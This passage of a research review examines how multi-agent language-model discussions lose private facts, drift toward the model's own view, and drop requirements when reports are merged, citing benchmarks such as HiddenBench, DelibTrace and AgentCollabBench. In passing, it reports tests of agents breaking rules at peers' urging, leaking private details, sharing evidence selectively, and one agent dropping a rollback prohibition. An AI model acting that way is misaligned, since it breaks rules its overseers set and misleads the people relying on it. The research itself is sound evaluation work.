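A single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2%, its best result, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An appointed dissenter has no better information than the other agents. It can delay a hasty agreement long enough for agents to share private facts, but it will also argue against a group that has found the right answer. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, by contrast, the dissenting peer already had the right answer.

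Larger groups tended to do worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 points in groups of four and only 0.6 points in groups of seven. But groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks, which the researchers wrote separately.

Part of the decline may come from the tasks themselves, because each extra agent brings another fact that the group needs. If each fact has an 80% chance of being mentioned, a group that needs three facts will hear all of them 51% of the time, and a group that needs seven will hear all of them 21% of the time. Accuracy would then fall as groups grow, even if no agent became less willing to share.

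### Which systems the benchmark resembles

Filtering with GPT-4.1 selected tasks in which the shared facts mislead the model but all the facts together lead it to the right answer. The 30.1% therefore describes how groups do on hidden profiles, not how often they fail in ordinary work. When the shared facts already favor the right option, a group can decide correctly even if private facts go unmentioned. The filtering did not cause the failure of discussion, because the agents in the filter never talked to one another.

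The benchmark most resembles systems in which each agent reads a source that the others cannot see, such as the teams of medical specialists and intelligence analysts that Li and colleagues mention. The benchmark has little in common with the debates in earlier sections, where every agent gets the same question and no private documents.

Even when agents read separate sources, developers usually know which agent reads which and can say so in the instructions. They can also give all the material to one agent if it fits in one prompt and no access rule forbids it. The results matter most where the material is too long or too sensitive to combine, or where nobody knows in advance which details will be important.

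### Results on newer models

Models from 2026 still often fail hidden-profile tasks when they discuss them in the ordinary way. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran the HiddenBench tasks on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning mode off. After two rounds of messages, the majority was right in 24.6% of discussions, whereas the same model was right 89.7% of the time when it had all the facts.

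The model then decided each task from the full transcript of the discussion. It scored 25.6%, less than the 35.9% it scored with only the task and the options. In the discussions, the agents had repeated the misleading shared facts and left out most of what would have corrected them. Only 1.7% of the private facts appeared in full in any message. That figure probably understates how much the agents shared, because the software looked for matching text and could miss a fact that an agent had shortened or reworded.

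Asking agents for evidence first helped one of two older models. When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their concrete observations before recommending an option, accuracy from the transcript rose from 30.8% to 55.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 30.3% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more elaborate remedy is to decide during the discussion which agent should speak and what to ask it. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, have every agent report a probability for each option after each message. From these reports and the transcript, a controller estimates how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. It then makes one of four requests:

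- Challenge the leading answer.
- Explain a disagreement.
- State a relevant fact that nobody has shared.
- Give the facts that best separate the options. This request goes to the agent that has spoken least.

The simplest version chooses among them by fixed rules. The table compares this version with discussion in a fixed speaking order and with agents that had all the facts but did not talk.

| Model | Fixed order | All facts, no discussion | Controller with fixed rules |
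|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 15 models | 28.5% | 73.1% | 84.3% |

Babu and colleagues also removed each request in turn. Removing the request to the quietest agent lowered accuracy the most, and removing the request for an unshared fact also lowered it substantially. Removing the challenge to the leading answer had only a modest effect. This supports the conclusion from forced disclosure that having agents state facts matters more than having them argue. But an agent asked for an unshared fact also learns that such facts exist, which agents in the original benchmark are not told.

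The second test in *Consilience* shows that a group can outscore a single agent that has all the facts. On travel-planning tasks, 12 models averaged 36.6% with all the facts in one prompt and 49.8% when the facts were divided among agents who then had an ordinary discussion. A low score in a full-information control may therefore mean that the model overlooked something in a long prompt, and a group might still solve the task.

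Asking helps because the agent that holds a fact may not know that another agent needs it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a table of service decisions and told another which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent first asked for the entry, and 74 when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit. A language model can also draw facts out of people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups mentioned an average of 2.3 private attributes of the correct candidate when a model addressed the whole group, and 1.7 without a model.

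In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, agents knew from the start that each held private information. In every round, they could add one private fact to a shared list. The study used nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench. Whether ordinary discussion fails thus depends partly on whether agents know that their information differs and can easily share it.

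But the agents did not share facts evenly. The study also used a hiring task in which each fact is one good point about one of two candidates, and the candidate with more good points is the right choice. All five agents read a briefing with three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has one private point for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent then sees the weaker candidate ahead 4 to 3, although the stronger candidate leads 11 to 8 when all the facts are combined.

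If every agent shares only the point that supports its current choice, each one sees the weaker candidate's lead grow to 8–3. Reasoning models tended to share selectively like this. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, more often revealed enough evidence to identify the right candidate but was worse at using it. Discussion helped more with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level in all six models tested both ways.

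### Rare facts and useful facts

If private facts are so often decisive, a system might give priority to the facts that the fewest agents have stated when a discussion is too long to pass on in full and the deciding agent gets only a selection. Imel and colleagues tested this on HiddenBench using scripted discussions in which agents stated all their facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, selecting the rarest facts first led to the right decision 88.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a written summary.

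The result comes from the design of HiddenBench, where private facts help and shared facts mislead, so a rule that favors rare facts also favors useful ones. Imel and colleagues therefore wrote 60 new decisions in which helpful and misleading facts can each be private or shared. In one, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier. The wrong supplier has passed every electrical safety inspection, a true and relevant fact that favors it, but it took nine days to answer urgent repair calls.

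The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B decided correctly. In the first three rows, it received a selection limited to about 60% of the full list's length. The average covers all eight ways of dividing the facts.

| Facts passed on | Useful facts private, misleading facts shared | Useful facts shared, misleading facts private | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 96.7% | 22.2% | 64.0% |
| Random selection | 53.9% | 76.1% | 64.5% |
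| Relevant facts first | 74.4% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| All facts | 54.4% | 91.1% | 73.1% |

On average, choosing the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random, and it failed badly when the misleading facts were the private ones. Putting relevant facts first was safer but still selected misleading facts, because those are relevant too. On hidden profiles, the relevance rule did worse than the rarest-first rule even when the researchers labeled every fact's relevance correctly. A system that doesn't know which facts are misleading can't solve this problem by counting how many agents stated each fact.

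The last row also shows a fault in the deciding agent. It had the same twelve facts in both arrangements, but was right 91.1% of the time when the useful ones were shared and 54.4% when they were private. This was partly because each fact had a label naming the agents who had stated it, and the model gave more weight to facts with several names. Without the labels, accuracy on hidden profiles rose by 14.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.8% to 97.2% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers had given the shared facts to every agent, so the extra names were not additional evidence. If several agents had checked a fact independently, giving it more weight could have been justified.

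### Dividing the evidence on purpose

Private information can also help a group. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) divided evidence among agents so that the agents would make fewer of the same mistakes. They took 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and collected up to 30 documents for each. Three GPT-5.4-mini agents all read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also read a different part of the rest. The agents wrote forecasts with reasons, read one another's, and forecast again. The system then averaged the final forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

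The table gives accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Version | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half the documents shared, two rounds with reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
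| 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| One round, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Two rounds, forecasts without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

Exchanging reasons had the largest effect. Agents that saw only each other's forecasts did worse than agents that did not communicate. An agent that sees another's forecast of 80% cannot tell which document led to it.

The evidence that dividing the documents helped is weaker. The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is about eight questions. Over three runs, the first version averaged a Brier score of 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so its advantage over sharing everything could be due to chance. Giving all three forecasts equal weight worsened the score to 0.196, so how the forecasts were averaged mattered about as much as how the documents were divided.

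Missing information also does less harm in the forecasting task than in HiddenBench. All the agents have the most relevant documents, and nobody chose those documents to favor a wrong answer. A group can still make a good forecast without one private document, but in the evacuation task, agents can judge a flooded bridge safe because they are missing a single fact.

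## Facts that drop out as discussion goes on

An agent can also state a fact at first and leave it out later. In the medical example, A might quote the cortisol value in its first reply but omit it from its next, which answers the arguments for an infection. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Using a method they call DelibTrace, they had groups of agents discuss moral dilemmas and news stories on which people disagree, and checked after each round which facts the agents' posts still contained.

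### Following facts through a discussion

The 710 ethics cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Wan and colleagues chose cases that readers disagreed on. The 1,044 news cases are articles, each paired with a yes-or-no question that GPT-5 wrote and that was likely to cause controversy.

GPT-5 prepared each case in four steps:

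- It split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own.
- It merged similar facts and dropped irrelevant ones, which left an average of 11.8 facts per ethics case and 15.8 per news case.
- It marked a fact as critical if the fact could influence the answer to the question. On average, 7.6 facts per ethics case and 8.2 per news case were critical.
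- It grouped the facts into four sets, which could overlap, to imitate people who each know part of the story. A set contained five or six facts on average, and every fact had to appear in at least one set.

Each agent received one set of facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. Its first post had to mention all its facts and argue for its answer. In each of three further rounds, it read other agents' posts and wrote one paragraph updating its view. Wan and colleagues varied the topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a fully connected group, every agent read every other agent's posts. In a chain, agents read only their immediate neighbors' posts, and in a tree, only posts from the agents directly above and below them. After each round, GPT-5 judged which facts each post expressed and which answer it supported.

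In one ethics case, the narrator has booked a trip abroad with a boyfriend whose passport expired in May 2018. After several reminders and a few arguments, the narrator plans to say nothing more and to travel alone if he doesn't renew it in time. One GPT-4.1 agent had to argue that this plan is wrong. In its first post, the agent mentioned the expiry date and the arguments. By its last post, it had dropped both, mentioning only "numerous reminders" and an unhealthy pattern, and it called the narrator's choice not wrong. Across the group, the share of facts that at least one agent stated fell from 100% to 40%.

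### Scoring retention and disagreement

DelibTrace measures retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts two sets have in common by the number of facts in either set. Let *B* be all the facts the group received and *P* all the facts in its latest posts, with *Bᵢ* and *Pᵢ* the same sets for agent *i*. The two scores are:

- System retention: |*B* ∩ *P*| / |*B* ∪ *P*|
- Agent retention: the average over all agents of |*Bᵢ* ∩ *Pᵢ*| / |*Bᵢ* ∪ *Pᵢ*|

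Suppose a case has seven facts. One agent starts with facts 1 to 4 and another with facts 4 to 7. After a round of discussion, the first agent states facts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the second states only 5 and 6. Together they still state six of the seven facts, so system retention is 86%. The first agent kept three of its four facts and added three, so it scores 3/7, or 43%. The second lost half its facts and added none, but scores higher, at 2/4, or 50%.

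The agent score therefore falls when agents learn from one another. The agent in the passport case started with six facts and ended with two of them plus one from another agent. It kept a third of its facts, but its score was 2/7, or 28.6%.

This effect can be large. An agent in an ethics case starts with an average of 4.3 of the 7.6 critical facts. If every agent ended up stating all the critical facts in its case, agent retention would be only about 57% on ethics and 46% on news. After one round in fully connected groups of Qwen agents, agent retention was 48.3% on ethics and 45.3% on news, while system retention was still 95.2% and 92.4%. A low agent score can therefore reflect sharing as well as forgetting, so the paper's agent-level losses of 60.5 to 84.8 percentage points overstate how much agents forgot.

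System retention doesn't have this problem. The group starts with nearly every fact on the list, so its posts can add almost none, and the score is the share of facts that at least one agent still states.

To measure disagreement, Wan and colleagues use stance entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents giving each answer, and the sum covers yes and no. With base-2 logarithms, four agents split 2–2 have an entropy of 1, a 3–1 split gives 0.81, and full agreement gives 0.

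### How many critical facts survived

The groups stated almost all the critical facts in their first posts. The table shows how well the systems retained the critical facts after three rounds of discussion.

| Model | Ethics, fully connected | Ethics, tree | Ethics, chain | News, fully connected | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
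| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

Wan and colleagues give the range of losses as 21.7% to 72.4%, although the chain of GPT-4.1 agents lost slightly more on news, 72.7%.

The choice of model mattered far more than the topology. GPT-4.1 may lose more facts because it writes less. When asked to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 86.6 words, Qwen 133.3 and Gemini 145.7. Connecting every agent to every other helped GPT-4.1 by 5 to 11 points, perhaps because more agents could pick up and repeat each fact. Topology changed the other two models' results by at most three points.

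Agents were more likely to drop facts that were not marked as critical. In the fully connected GPT-4.1 groups, the reported averages imply that only about 8% of these facts survived, a far lower share than for critical facts. Some of this loss is desirable, since a good summary leaves out less important facts.

Wan and colleagues tested whether discussion causes the loss by having GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news, these agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in fully connected discussions, so rewriting alone explains less than a third of the loss.

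The rest of the loss comes from reading other posts, but agents are not necessarily conforming to those posts. An agent in a discussion has to answer several posts in one paragraph, which leaves less room for its own facts. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a control in which agents read explanations of unrelated problems. A similar control here would show whether any long prompt makes agents leave out facts.

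### Whether the facts are really gone

An agent that leaves a fact out of its last post could still have it in context and provide it if another agent asked. In many systems the agent would still have the fact, because agents keep their source documents or the full conversation.

In DelibTrace, agents often can't see a lost fact when they write their final posts. After the first post, each agent's prompt contains the question, its own previous post and the other agents' posts, but not its original facts or its assigned answer. If no agent states a fact in one round, no agent can read it in the next. When agents wrote their final posts, the only lost facts they could still see were those that disappeared in that round.

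The losses are real, but the design of the experiment contributes to them. Wan and colleagues prompted agents to keep their known facts as much as possible, and they conclude from the continuing losses that the models have a fundamental limitation. But agents cannot reread their original facts once those facts are no longer in the prompt. The experiments have no condition in which agents receive their original facts again in every round, so nobody knows how much of the loss would remain. The results apply most directly to systems that save space by passing on only the latest messages.

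It is also uncertain which facts are critical. Three annotators each chose which of two facts mattered for the issue, and their choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They agreed with one another less on this task (0.541) than when they judged which answer a post supported (0.947). GPT-5 also applied the label broadly, to about 64% of the facts in ethics cases and 52% in news cases. Many of these facts could be lost without changing anyone's verdict, unlike the cortisol value in the medical example.

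The finding that facts disappear doesn't depend on these labels, since system losses measured over all facts were even larger, ranging from 30.5% to 82.8%. But the measured losses do depend on how GPT-5 assessed the posts, because it was instructed to count a fact only if the post fully supported it. A post saying that the passport expired long ago would not count as stating that it expired in May 2018. Some of the "lost" facts may therefore survive in a vaguer form.

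### What the surviving facts support

Detailed facts disappeared more often than general ones. GPT-5 rated each fact from 1 (a specific detail) to 5 (a highly compressed statement). Surviving facts averaged 2.73, and those that disappeared averaged 2.33. The difference is modest, and the scoring rule may explain part of it, because a vague paragraph can fully express a general fact but not a detailed one.

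A list of true facts can still mislead if it omits important ones. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the full list of facts with the subset that at least one agent still stated, and judge whether the subset could give readers a significantly wrong understanding. GPT-5 judged that it could in 31.0% of ethics cases and 33.9% of news cases after one round, and in 64.5% of ethics cases and 58.4% of news cases after three.

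For facts that every agent stated, the rate was around 90% or higher. It had already reached 96.6% on ethics and 90.3% on news after the first round and hardly changed afterwards, so it reflects how few facts all the agents had in common more than the effect of continued discussion.

These rates are hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues did not test equally short lists chosen by a careful summarizer for comparison. GPT-5 also judged bare lists of facts, not the posts that readers would see. Cases with lower retention were more often misleading, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 on ethics and −0.31 on news), so which facts disappear seems to matter as well as how many.

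The researchers also tested whether discussion can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. They selected 100 ethics cases in which people almost all agreed on the verdict and a single model that read the full story got it right. After discussion, the agents' majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of cases. Since 19.2% of 100 cases is not a whole number, the figure is presumably an average over several runs or settings.

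It does not show that lost facts caused the errors. Because the single model was right in every selected case, the group could only do as well or worse. The agents also started with partial information, and if they were assigned answers, as in the main experiment, some began by arguing for the wrong verdict. Such a group could reach the wrong verdict even if no facts were lost. Isolating the effect of lost facts would require repeating the same discussions with the facts kept in every prompt.

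### Drift toward the model's own view

The agents agreed more with each round, as shown by falling stance entropy. To find out what they were agreeing on, Wan and colleagues asked each underlying model the same question directly, with the full description of the case. The group's majority gave the same answer as the model in 58.7% to 75.6% of cases, depending on the model, topology and type of case. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion pulls groups toward the view the model already favors.

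These matches are weak evidence for that conclusion. The model answered after reading the full description, so a group that had combined all its facts would often give the same answer. With only two possible answers, many matches would also occur by chance. Wan and colleagues also report Brier scores, which here compare the share of agents answering yes with the model's answer. Fully connected Qwen groups scored 0.289 on ethics and 0.274 on news. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a group would get by always splitting evenly, so these groups were not reliably moving toward the model's answer.

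Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's view and checked whether the agents followed. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents with Republican and Democratic life stories debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only that it was an American, provided a measure of the model's own leaning. During the debates, the partisan agents moved toward this agent's position. They moved in the same direction when it was absent, and even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate.

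The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written by an agent with a given political identity. Agents using the retrained model kept their original life stories, but their views moved toward that identity. This shows that the underlying model influences where such debates end, at least for the small, older models they tested.

Newer models show a similar drift, and much of it happens even without discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six agents Korean personas and had them debate policy questions for three rounds. With GPT-6 Sol, groups reached similar final positions on six of seven questions, whether they had started unanimous for one side, evenly split or unanimous for the other. The researchers then had each agent argue for three rounds while seeing only its own earlier posts. In five of the six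 models tested, the groups ended in nearly the same place as they had with discussion.

Writing more arguments seems to be enough to move an agent toward the view its model favors. When agents answered the survey again without writing anything in between, GPT-6 Sol changed 16% of its answers, but the groups stayed close to evenly split.

Agents may come to agree more and state fewer facts for different reasons. In DelibTrace, agents lost many more facts when they read other posts. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, agents shifted their positions about as much without reading other posts as with reading them. Wan and colleagues' control without discussion measured facts but not stances, so it cannot show whether their agents would also have converged alone.

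### Attempts to preserve facts and disagreement

Wan and colleagues told some agents to be stubborn, giving strong priority to their original view, and others to be highly receptive to arguments. The stubborn groups kept much more disagreement, measured as stance entropy, but retention of facts changed little and inconsistently. This makes sense given the prompts, because an agent can keep its answer without having the facts that supported it.

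A shorter instruction can also keep an agent from changing its position. Jang and colleagues found that about half the agents changed sides when the prompt did not repeat their starting position. Repeating it in one line sharply reduced these changes in every model. This may help keep several viewpoints in a discussion, but it would preserve a wrong answer just as well as a right one.

On news, groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of critical facts after three rounds, compared with 35.7% for groups combining GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of this difference probably comes from which models were in the groups rather than from mixing models from different developers. When Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen in separate groups, average retention across the three was 53% to 56%, depending on the topology. Groups combining all three did only four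 to seven points better than that, and worse than all-Gemini or all-Qwen groups.

Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. In six of eight comparisons by Bertalanič and Fortuna, teams that mixed two small models were less accurate than teams using only the better of the two. On GSM-Hard, for example, debates between Qwen and Llama agents reached 33.7% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for Qwen agents alone.

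Stopping earlier would also preserve more facts. Fully connected GPT-4.1 groups working on news retained 65.9% of critical facts after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three. A third round also made results worse in the forecasting study. Li and colleagues suggest that two rounds had already spread most of the private evidence and that further discussion mainly pushed the agents toward consensus.

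Wan and colleagues propose keeping a shared evidence ledger, a record of the facts outside the discussion, but did not test one. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) tested a similar idea in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*. In their system, each agent keeps its own evidence in its prompt throughout. When an agent mentions a piece of evidence, a program finds the original sentence and sends it once per round to every agent that lacks it, continuing in later rounds even if nobody mentions it again. The program does not pass on the agents' reasoning or answers.

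This raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points over ordinary message passing on HiddenBench, navigation puzzles and questions that require several documents. Most of the tests used small open models, but with reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Luna also gained 63 points on HiddenBench and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 59.

The evidence had to be kept separate from the agents' arguments, but a neutral paraphrase worked almost as well as the original wording. When the program instead forwarded the sentences in which agents had restated the evidence, accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points. Many of those sentences came from agents arguing for a wrong answer, or also repeated a misleading fact that every agent already had. In groups of 16 on HiddenBench, adding the agents' reasoning and answers to the forwarded evidence cut accuracy from 88% to 44% with Qwen3-8B and from 88% to 54% with Olmo-3-7B.

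Keeping facts in an agent's prompt was not enough to make answers accurate. Agents in the ordinary condition also kept their own evidence, and when Siboni and colleagues added the full history of messages each agent had received, accuracy reached only 5% to 22%. Accuracy was lower, at 2% to 9%, with a summary written by a language model and limited to the same length as the forwarded evidence.

These tests measured whether the agents reached the right answer, not how many facts stay in a discussion of a contested issue. They also used tasks in which the shared facts alone lead to a wrong answer or to none, which favors a system that stops agents from repeating shared facts. The program can forward a fact only after the agent that holds it has mentioned it. It also doesn't check whether the evidence is true, and accuracy fell when the researchers planted a false sentence.

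## Requirements lost where several reports are merged

In the medical example, even if A quotes the cortisol value in its reply, the synthesizer can leave it out of the group's report. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) measures how often requirements are lost in a similar way in teams of two to six agents that write software, deploy it or build data pipelines. People wrote 39 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rest, and two of the researchers reviewed each draft.

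The benchmark's 900 tasks cover four kinds of failure. Three groups of tasks test whether agents break a rule when their peers invite them to, whether a false claim spreads through the team, and whether private details leak into the team's next job. The remaining 232 tasks test how far agents pass a requirement along.

### Following a marker through a team

The requirement includes a marker, a made-up identifier such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 that agents should copy exactly. The researchers put the marker in the instructions of one agent at the start of the workflow, and a program searches every agent's output for it.

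The program assigns each agent to a layer. Agents that receive no messages are in layer 0, and every other agent is one layer deeper than the deepest agent that sends it messages. The score is the deepest layer in which the marker appears, divided by the deepest layer in the team. In a chain of four agents, the layers run from 0 to 3, so if the third agent writes the marker and the fourth does not, the score is 2/3, or 67%.

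The tasks use five topologies, shown here with four agents:

| Topology | Who writes to whom |
|---|---|
| Linear chain | A → B → C → D |
| Branching tree | A → B, A → C, C → D |
| Converging | A → D, B → D, C → D |
| Fully connected | Every agent writes to every other |
| Custom graph | Any other pattern, such as A → B → C → D → A |

In a converging team, the other agents' work eventually reaches one final agent. At least one agent along the way, here D, must merge separate reports.

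### A plan without its retention rule

In one data-engineering task, three GPT 4.1 mini agents reported to a fourth. One report contained the marker DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, which meant that the team had to keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with codes.

The fourth agent's implementation plan covered how data would enter the system, where the software would run and how heavily it should use the processors, but it left out the marker and the two rules. The plan looked complete, so a reader who had not seen the three reports would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

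In another task, the synthesizer had only two reports to merge. One required all software packages to come from an approved private registry and labeled this a "Critical Security Constraint". The synthesizer wrote a full deployment file, with settings for the number of copies, updates and resource limits, but left out the registry rule.

### Scores by topology

The table shows each model's average score.

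| Model | Chain | Tree | Converging | Fully connected | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 20.7% | 100% | 90.4% |

All four models scored lowest in converging teams. The scores include partial credit for markers that got only partway, so they don't measure how often a marker reached the last agent. The marker reached the last agent in 20 of the 45 converging tasks with GPT 4.1 mini, 26 with Gemini, 35 with Qwen and 9 with Llama.

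Topology explains 7% of the variance in scores for Qwen, 15% for Gemini, 23% for GPT 4.1 mini and 40% for Llama. These figures don't isolate the effect of merging, because they cover all five topologies, including those in which agents can read the original message directly and score nearly perfectly. For GPT 4.1 mini, the gap of 26.5 points between chains and converging teams narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058). The gap has the same direction in all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the models all worked on the same tasks, so any peculiarities in those tasks could have affected all four.

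The scoring rule also exaggerates the gap. When three agents report to a fourth, the team has only two layers, so a marker scores zero if the fourth agent drops it. A four-agent chain still scores 67% if it loses the marker at its last step.

The perfect scores of fully connected groups are harder to interpret. The layer rule starts from agents that receive no messages, but every agent in a fully connected group receives them. In 12 of the 45 converging tasks, no report that reached the Llama synthesizer contained the marker, almost always because the agent that had it never wrote it down. Llama agents probably sometimes made that mistake in fully connected groups too, so the 100% may partly come from how the program counted layers.

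In Mazumder and colleagues' results, the choice of model affected scores about as much as the topology did, although they argue that a more capable model is no substitute for a better topology. Qwen scored higher in converging teams than GPT 4.1 mini and Llama did in chains. None of the four models tested was among the strongest of 2026, and the results don't show how much a stronger one would lose.

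### Where the marker disappears

Counting losses step by step avoids the problem with partial credit. For every message from an agent that had written the marker, Mazumder and colleagues checked whether the recipient wrote it too. The first two columns of figures give the share of these steps where the marker disappeared. The last column comes from their classification of failed tasks and counts only cases where at least one incoming report contained the marker.

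| Model | Steps in chains | Steps in converging teams | Lost by the synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 8 of 43 (19%) |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% | 22 of 33 (67%) |

A step in a converging team lost the marker 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as a step in a chain, depending on the model. That comparison includes steps before and after the merge. The range is similar when only the synthesizer's losses are counted, at about 1.7 to 4.4 times the rate in chains.

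The marker failed to reach the last agent in 90 of the 180 runs in converging teams. The synthesizer dropped it in 47 of them. In 22, it never reached the synthesizer, and in 21 of those the first agent had the marker in its instructions but never wrote it in a message. A better merge could not have recovered the marker in those 21 runs because no agent mentioned it, as happens with most of the private facts in HiddenBench.

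In the other 21 failures, the synthesizer kept the marker and a later agent dropped it. According to the published counts, at most 44 steps occurred outside the merge, so these later agents seem to have lost the marker at at least as high a rate as the synthesizers did. Some of them may also have been merging reports. If not, something else about these tasks makes markers easy to lose.

### Whether single-source requirements fare worse

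Mazumder and colleagues propose that a synthesizer weighing competing reports discards what only one of them contains. The recorded losses fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. Every marker starts with one agent, and in a converging team each agent writes to only one other, so the marker can reach the synthesizer in only one report. Without tasks in which two or three reports state the same requirement, we can't tell whether repetition would have saved it.

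Other causes would produce the same losses. A synthesizer has more material to fit into one document, much as the agents in DelibTrace had to answer several posts in one paragraph. It may also have to choose between incompatible instructions. In the paper's opening example, one agent passes on a verified software package, another specifies a different package, and the final agent deploys the second.

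The researchers tried to rule out two simpler explanations, path length and the number of inputs. Both correlated weakly with the score (−0.18 and −0.07). If the number of inputs makes no difference, that also counts against their own proposal, since a requirement in one of five reports is more outnumbered than a requirement in one of two.

But we can't conclude much from these correlations. Chains have long paths and lose few markers, while converging teams have short paths and lose many, so pooling them can hide an effect of path length within each topology. If the measure of inputs averages over all agents in a team, it can't show whether any agent merges reports. Any chain, tree or converging team of four agents has three links, so the average is 0.75 inputs per agent.

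The tasks also differ, because the researchers designed each one for a particular topology. A code review naturally runs as a chain, while a plan with several contributors naturally converges. The researchers balanced the topologies by subject and difficulty, and a sample with 25 tasks per topology gave similar results. This doesn't balance the kind of document the last agent writes. A reviewer who passes code along may have more reason to copy an identifier than a planner who summarizes three reports. A cleaner test would give a synthesizer the same reports each time and vary only how many contain the requirement.

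### Missing markers and missing requirements

A synthesizer could drop the identifier but keep the rule, for example by writing that the team must store raw data for 97 days, and the program would count that as a loss. To check for this, Mazumder and colleagues compared the words of the identifier with the synthesizer's output in all 47 cases and found no overlap. They concluded that the requirement had disappeared rather than been reworded.

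That check is weaker than it sounds. The researchers list "registry" among the chance matches of letter sequences, not among the shared words, so the check appears to have treated each identifier as one long word. Even a plan that stated the 97-day rule in ordinary English would have shown no overlap with RTN97DAYS. The two examples are more convincing because the researchers describe the plans' content, and the rules themselves are missing. It is unknown how many of the other 45 cases are like these two.

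Exact matching can also miss a loss. An agent that copies the identifier without its meaning gets full credit, even though the next agent may not know what the identifier requires.

The study doesn't report whether teams that lost a marker did worse at their tasks. Some losses would do no harm, for instance if the team would have used the approved registry anyway, but others could change what an agent does. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes runs in which a single agent had to investigate a failed deployment without rolling back the live system. The runs began with the same two steps and diverged only after the prohibition had dropped out of one agent's summary of its earlier work. These case studies make the danger plausible, but they don't show how often a lost requirement leads to a wrong action.

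### False claims fade at the merge too

Merging reports can also filter out false claims. In the benchmark's test of false beliefs, the researchers gave one agent a false statement, and another model judged what share of later responses relied on it. For all four models, the share was lowest in converging teams. With GPT 4.1 mini, it was 7.1% in converging teams and 22.6% in fully connected groups; with Llama, it was 25.6% and 49.2%. Only Llama's differences between topologies were statistically significant, and the researchers did not trace whether the synthesizer stopped the false claim.

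A synthesizer that keeps every item reported by only one source will also keep that source's mistakes, as with the rarest-first rule that Imel and colleagues tested. Requirements are easier to handle than disputed facts, because a system can label them as requirements before merging begins and treat them differently from an agent's opinions.

### Repeating requirements at the merge

Mazumder and colleagues suggest "explicit constraint echoing", in which the synthesizer restates the constraints it has received. They leave testing it to future work, and the related designs below don't test it either.

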